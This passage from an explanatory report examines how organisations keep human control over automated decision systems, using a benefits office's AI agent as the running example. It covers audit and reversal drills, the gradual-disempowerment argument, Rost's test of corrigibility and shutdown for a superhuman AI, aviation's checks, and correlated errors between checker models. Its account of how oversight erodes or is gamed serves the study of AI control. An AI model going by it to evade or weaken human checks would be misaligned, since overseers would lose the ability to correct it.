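| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract or law requires it | Channels for raising concerns | Corrective action | Event logs and internal audits |
| US commitments | No | None directly | None directly | Possibly, through outside audits |

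These frameworks are weakest on reversal. Stopping a system or approving an action beforehand can prevent harm, but none of them sets a deadline for repaying a claimant. An organisation could comply with all of them and discover only after a mistake that repayment takes three months.

### Explain one decision and undo another

An auditor could pick one of last year's deductions at random and ask the benefits office to account for it by the end of the day, using only records the office holds itself. The auditor should choose from the list of payments rather than the agent's log, since a sample from the log would miss any deduction that wasn't logged. To pass, staff would have to show what the agent did, which wage records it used, who authorised it and why the law allowed the deduction.

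A single success doesn't reveal much about the other deductions. If every case in a random sample passes, a rough formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases tested**

After 30 successes in a row, the office could be fairly confident that it can explain at least 90% of its deductions. It would need about 300 to be equally confident of 99%. This would show that the records are good, but the deductions could still be wrong. Staff might cheat by adding a reason to the file once they know which case the auditor has chosen. The auditor can prevent this by copying the records before naming the case.

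Practising a reversal tests whether the office can act on what its records show. The office could set up a test claimant with a real bank account, make a wrong deduction and have someone object to it. It should measure the time from when the objection arrives to when the money reaches the account. If this takes four days and rent is due in three, the office has failed, even if every department did its part on time.

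In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database while trying to fix a fault. The company then found that it had no regular backups, because the backup program had been failing and the warning emails never reached staff. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier. A practice restoration would have revealed the missing backups before the data was deleted.

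A fast practice reversal shows that the office can undo one deduction of that kind, but not that staff could undo 360, so the office should occasionally test a batch. Managers can make the time look better by warning everyone beforehand, picking an easy case or stopping the clock when a clerk presses "repay". An outsider who chooses the case and checks the bank account makes this harder.

### Follow an objection and check the overrides

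An auditor could test whether objections change anything beyond the case in question by taking an objection that the office upheld six months ago and checking whether anyone with power over the rule saw the evidence, and whether they corrected the fault or gave reasons for leaving the rule alone. The auditor can then invent a claimant whose records contain the same fault and run the case through the current model, without letting the agent act. If the office says it fixed the fault but the model still flags the case, the correction didn't work.

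The department behind Robodebt would have failed this test for years. A pass shows that evidence has once led to a correction, or at least a reasoned refusal. An office can game the test by offering its best example or by writing an exception that covers only the original claimant. The auditor should therefore choose the objection at random and change the name, employer and dates in the invented case. If there are no objections, the auditor can submit one and track how it is handled.

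Counting overrides (cases in which a caseworker rejects the system's result) can mislead, though it seems easier. Suppose 120 of the month's 1,200 flags are wrong, and caseworkers reject 120 flags. If they chose those 120 at random, only about 12 of the rejections would be correct. They would let off about 108 people who owed money and approve deductions from about 108 who didn't.

A second person therefore has to check a sample of both the rejected and the approved flags. If most rejections are right and few wrong flags get through, the reviewers can tell right flags from wrong ones and are free to act on their judgment. An override count on its own is very easy to manipulate. A manager can set a quota of rejections to make reviewers look independent, or require a long form for every rejection to make the model look accurate.

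### A day without the system

The benefits office could also turn its agent off for a day and have people do the work. With about 60 deductions a day and 20 minutes for each, it would need roughly three caseworkers. The model could keep running with its results hidden from them, so that the office can compare the two sets of answers afterwards. If the software also calculated payments that people depend on, the office should rehearse first on copies of real cases, because a test shouldn't leave claimants without money.

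If staff finish the day's cases correctly, the office could probably cope with an outage like Anthropic's six-hour one in June. It still would not know whether it could cope with an outage of almost three weeks, which is how long customers were without Fable 5. Over that time, postponed work would pile up, and the three caseworkers would have other duties to return to.

Managers can make the test day look easy by choosing a quiet one, bringing in extra people or putting off difficult cases, and staff may turn to another chatbot. To make the result more credible, somebody outside the team should choose the date, and the office should count the unfinished cases the next morning. Someone who doesn't report to the system's owner should run all five tests and send the results to a person who can pay for repairs. If an office passes every test every year, its tests are probably too easy.

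### Do audits and drills improve results?

No published trial seems to have compared organisations that run these five tests with similar ones that don't. The evidence on audits and drills in other fields is better, but mixed.

AI products have improved after public audits. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were least accurate for darker-skinned women. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies outside the original audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The researchers hadn't chosen the audited companies at random, but the size and timing of the changes suggest that publicity helped.

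A stronger experiment comes from Indonesia, where the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects. In randomly chosen villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that officials could not account for fell by about eight percentage points. Olken measured theft and overcharging rather than faulty software, but the result shows people can behave differently when they know somebody will check.

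In medicine, the effect of checking is usually smaller. A 2012 Cochrane review covered 140 trials in which doctors and nurses received measurements of their own performance. The share who followed recommended practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points, but the results varied widely. Feedback worked better when staff started from a low level and received specific targets and a plan for reaching them.

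Requiring organisations to commission audits may achieve very little. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. Employers can largely decide whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the remaining employers were breaking it.

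Drills have also had mixed results. After a hospital in Bristol, England, began regular training for emergencies in childbirth, the rate of babies born in poor condition fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000. The study compared the hospital before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed. A later trial across 12 Scottish maternity units found no clear benefit. At a health system in San Diego, researchers sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees over eight months. Those who received training after falling for one did only slightly better than those who received none.

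The phishing exercise was meant to make people more vigilant, as is telling caseworkers to watch for wrong flags. A practice reversal has a more modest aim. It can reveal a missing backup or a slow payment even if nobody becomes more careful, but it helps only if somebody then fixes the problem. A government with many benefits offices could test whether the drills help by running them monthly in half the offices, chosen at random, and comparing how long claimants in each group wait for wrongly withheld money.

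## Whether control must weaken as automation grows

A benefits office could pass all five tests this year and still lose control of its agent over the next ten years. If the agent makes few visible mistakes, a manager who has to save money may stop replacing caseworkers who retire, and later drop the monthly checks those caseworkers did. Some researchers expect most organisations to make similar choices because they keep benefiting from automation.

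### The erosion argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Competition rewards organisations that act faster and more cheaply.
2. As software takes over the rest of the work, human judgement becomes the slow and expensive step.
3. Organisations therefore cut it.
4. People who no longer make decisions lose the skill to judge them and the standing to object.
5. Formal authority stays where it was, but practical control has moved to the software and whoever configures it.

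This outcome doesn't require anyone to want it or the software to seek power. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that the loss becomes permanent, because rebuilding expertise would compete for money with systems that already seem to work. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to challenge decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, and safeguards such as a register of challenges only delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence for those assumptions.

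### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument and applies it to whole societies. It begins by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

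If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. An employer has little reason to give in to strikers whom software can replace, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies needs less from its citizens. AI would also pursue any harmful goals that these systems already reward, and do so more effectively than people.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human control in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state just when it depends less on them. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens to them or even to secure basic necessities.

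Part of the process, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", could start before the software works well. A head of benefits who expects next year's model to calculate entitlements has little reason to train new caseworkers to do it. If the model then performs poorly, the office has to use it anyway because it has too few trained caseworkers.

They think that laws requiring human oversight would mostly be stopgaps. The more such a law costs an organisation, the more the organisation gains by evading it, and countries that keep strict rules may fall behind those that don't. Officials might also need more AI to review what the first AI did.

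Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American national income paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy still depends heavily on human labour. They also cite states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. That comparison is imperfect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

The rest is prediction, since nobody has yet observed AI replacing most human work, people losing their influence as a result, or those losses reinforcing each other until they become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the trend, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but report no measurements.

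### The paradox of competence

People can object to a failure only if they find out about it. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that capable administrations deal with more of their AI failures internally, so fewer reach the public. Niu calls this the paradox of competence.

The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while officials controlled what the emperors read. Late in the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who had started as messengers came to choose which reports reached the emperor first. Niu thinks software that finds and ranks documents and drafts decisions can gain a similar power.

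Niu looked for the paradox in data from ten industrial democracies, comparing each country with itself over time from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures, recorded any incident in the country in a given year. The explanatory measure was the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1.

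A 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded an incident. With only ten countries, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1, so there may be no link. A second statistical method gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries. Niu found no link between online services and the number of incidents per person.

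Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a country that has few incidents from one where few are recorded. The database also includes failures by private companies, which may have little to do with how well a government runs its tax website. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements of it.

Niu's examples are more persuasive than the statistics. Robodebt ran for years in Australia, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Both countries score very highly for digital government. The two scandals show that a competent administration can do serious harm without much public notice, but they don't show that its competence was the reason few people noticed.

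One of Niu's remedies, having organisations log the evidence their software found but left out and the reason, would also improve reconstruction. If the benefits agent retrieved a payslip but ranked it too low to use, a log of only the evidence behind the flag would omit the payslip.

### Governing what nobody can follow

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would happen if people could no longer understand the system they were supposed to oversee. Rost argues that theories of government assume a roughly equal level of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. For example, voters can follow a minister's reasons, and legislators can tell whether a central bank has kept inflation down.

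Rost turns this into a test with six dimensions and rejects any proposal that fails on one of them. The test begins with existing institutions, then moves to an imaginary AI far more capable than any human institution. This AI has a limited role under a constitution and sincerely tries to do its job. People can suspend it and must periodically renew its mandate.

| Dimension | Question | Existing institution | Result for the imaginary AI |
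|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS scores are secret, but people could follow the method if they saw it | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand answers and impose penalties? | Legislators can question central bankers and replace them | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators had to give up power within six months | Depends on technical progress |
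| Non-domination | Can people contest and restrain its power? | Courts and member states can resist the European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower bodies can't? | National parliaments can make the Commission reconsider a draft law | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Does everything else still work if it breaks down? | Regulators added further layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | Fails, but better design might help |

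The AI fails on four of the six. Rost also finds that checks that normally work independently would fail together. A central bank, for example, may explain itself badly, but legislators can still judge its record and replace its governor. But if nobody can evaluate the AI's reasoning or its results, explanations, penalties and challenges all become ineffective.

One objection is that Rost assumes the conclusion by judging a mind that people can't follow against standards that require them to follow it. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. So not everything fails the test, but the imaginary AI still fails largely because of how Rost defines it.

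The warning about checks failing together is more useful, because it applies to ordinary software. At the benefits office, hearing appeals, auditing flags and overruling the model all require somebody who can work out a claimant's entitlement. If the last person with that skill leaves, the office loses all three checks, even though each has its own procedure and manager.

### Why change may be slower

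Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon its effects arrive. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but testing them on patients still takes years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform.

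They also describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes can kill, organisations adopt AI decades after its invention, largely because of safety concerns. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

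A slow pace gives organisations time to notice such faults, but it doesn't refute the erosion argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, and a hospital that loses a skill over twenty years has still lost it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether institutions will use the extra time to adapt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to push back. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out organised resistance and differences between political systems. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

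Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect economic and political pressure to overwhelm it. Both sides can find support in history. Jedlička cites examples including the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, but acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject another part of the prediction, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AI with general human-level abilities would not necessarily produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, organisations will still have employees who can notice faults, but someone must also have a duty to listen to them.

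### How aviation kept its checks

Control did not collapse as automation grew in aviation. Software has flown airliners for most of each journey for decades, yet investigators can usually establish why one crashes. Flying has also become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, weather forecasts and training contributed to this as well as automation.

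In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Searchers took almost two years to find the flight recorders, nearly 4,000 metres down. Investigators used them to work out what the instruments had shown and how the crew had reacted. Regulators then changed how pilots train for such failures.

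Several conditions make this possible. The law requires recorders built to survive a crash. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. In the United States, an independent board investigates. The transport department must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. This is close to Tran's authoritative corrigibility, although the department can still reject the recommendations.

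The aviation industry also learns from flights that land safely. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. Airlines use software to search data from routine flights for warning signs, such as planes approaching the runway too fast.

Competition weakens these checks less because every airline has to meet the same basic rules. A company can't offer cheaper tickets by leaving out the recorders. Airlines also share a reputation, since a crash can frighten people away from all of them.

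The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens where those protections are weaker. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model, and the US regulator had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, in October 2018, the regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

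Investigators explained both crashes, but commercial pressure had undermined the checks that should have prevented them. This supports part of the erosion argument, even in the industry with perhaps the best record of learning from accidents.

Aviation's greatest advantage over a benefits office is that nobody can overlook a crash. A wrong deduction affects one household, often a poor one, and may never be recorded as a mistake, so the office needs its random checks.

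### How well the steps hold up

Competition seems to reward speed in some businesses. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes after managers asked for twice the output. A city benefits office has no rival that could take its claimants, but financial pressure can weaken checks even without competition. The Australian government, for example, introduced Robodebt to save money. Elected politicians can choose to relieve that pressure.

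Organisations do also cut human judgement, but this doesn't always weaken control. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did, so replacing the reviewers removed very little protection. By contrast, Robodebt, which also removed officers' checks, did enormous harm.

Studies disagree about whether people lose their skills as automation grows, and regular practice can preserve those skills. But even skilled staff may lack the standing to have their warnings acted on. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned the head of her department about Robodebt, still had the skill to see that something was wrong, but nobody was obliged to act on her warning. A law or an internal rule could have created that obligation.

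Advisers in the Polish job centres had the formal right to overrule the algorithm but could seldom use it, so power had moved away from the people who officially held it. But such shifts can be reversed. Poland abandoned the algorithm in 2019, and Australia ended Robodebt after its own lawyers and courts rejected it. Both systems were fairly simple, and the agencies could work without them. Reversal would be harder for a government that depended on AI for most of its work, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

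The steps therefore describe a real tendency, but organisations do not have to follow it. How far they follow it depends mainly on what checks cost, who bears the consequences of mistakes, and whether software can take over some of the checking.

### Is checking cheaper than doing?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 times 97 is correct. A person can therefore oversee a system that is better at a task than they are, as long as its answers come in a form they can check.

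But an organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers compares the cost of human checking with the cost of the automated work. A caseworker may need 20 minutes to check a flag that the model produced almost for free. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this gap. Computing power lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it rises if results take a long time to appear or experts who can judge them are scarce. Organisations then have a reason to use AI without checking it, and hidden risks build up.

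AI can also make checking faster. Reopening three months of flags by hand to find the wage fault would take the benefits office 1,200 hours. Software might search the wage records and pick out 400 likely duplicates, including 324 of the 360 wrong flags. Checking those would take about 133 hours. The office would still have to find the other 36, but it could repay most people much sooner.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, proposes extending this advantage to outside overseers by giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the most advanced AI. Otherwise, a government could use that AI to produce decisions faster than anyone could examine them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that checks developed over centuries for human speeds may not work at AI speeds.

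Easier checking helps most where people have something to check against, such as a payslip. Nobody can look up whether a new benefits policy will leave people better off in ten years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI is also weaker at open-ended work like this, so organisations have less reason to automate it. That protection would disappear if AI became good at such work before people found a way to judge the results.

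### Can rivals afford to keep their checks?

Suppose two companies bid to run the office's overpayment checks. One pays caseworkers €30 an hour to review all 1,200 flags, which costs €12,000 a month. The other skips the review, bids €12,000 less and wins the contract.

The city could change this by charging the winner €150 for every wrong deduction. A company that reviewed nothing would then owe €18,000 a month for its 120 mistakes. Review would pay for itself if caseworkers caught at least 80 of them. If they caught only 50, the city would have to raise the charge to €240 for review to pay for itself.

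The charge also works only if someone finds the mistakes. If the city relied on appeals and only six wrongly flagged people appealed, the careless company would pay €900 and keep its advantage. Random audits would give the city a much better estimate of what the company owed. Rivals can therefore afford checks if everyone has to make them, or if whoever skips them pays for the harm. A government can arrange this within its own city or country, but countries would have to agree on it with each other, and Kulveit and colleagues have better grounds for pessimism there.

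### Does a second program add independent control?

Software can check far more cases than people can, but a second program helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one program misses 10% of the office's 120 wrong flags, 12 get through. A second program that misses 10% for unrelated reasons would catch all but about one of those 12. If it missed half of them, six would remain.

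Programs tend to share mistakes even when different people write them. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and tested each on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

Language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another supplier's model as a checker therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent.

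Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could restrain each other. This would reduce the danger of depending on a single system, but people would still need a way to judge which one was right when the systems disagreed.

A checker probably gains more independence from using different evidence than from using a different model. A program that compares each flag with the claimant's payslips can catch duplicate wages even if the same supplier made both programs, because the payslips contain information that the first program never used. The person in charge of the checker should also not have a target for recovering money. Even then, a checker can apply only the standard it is given, and in Robodebt the standard itself was unlawful.
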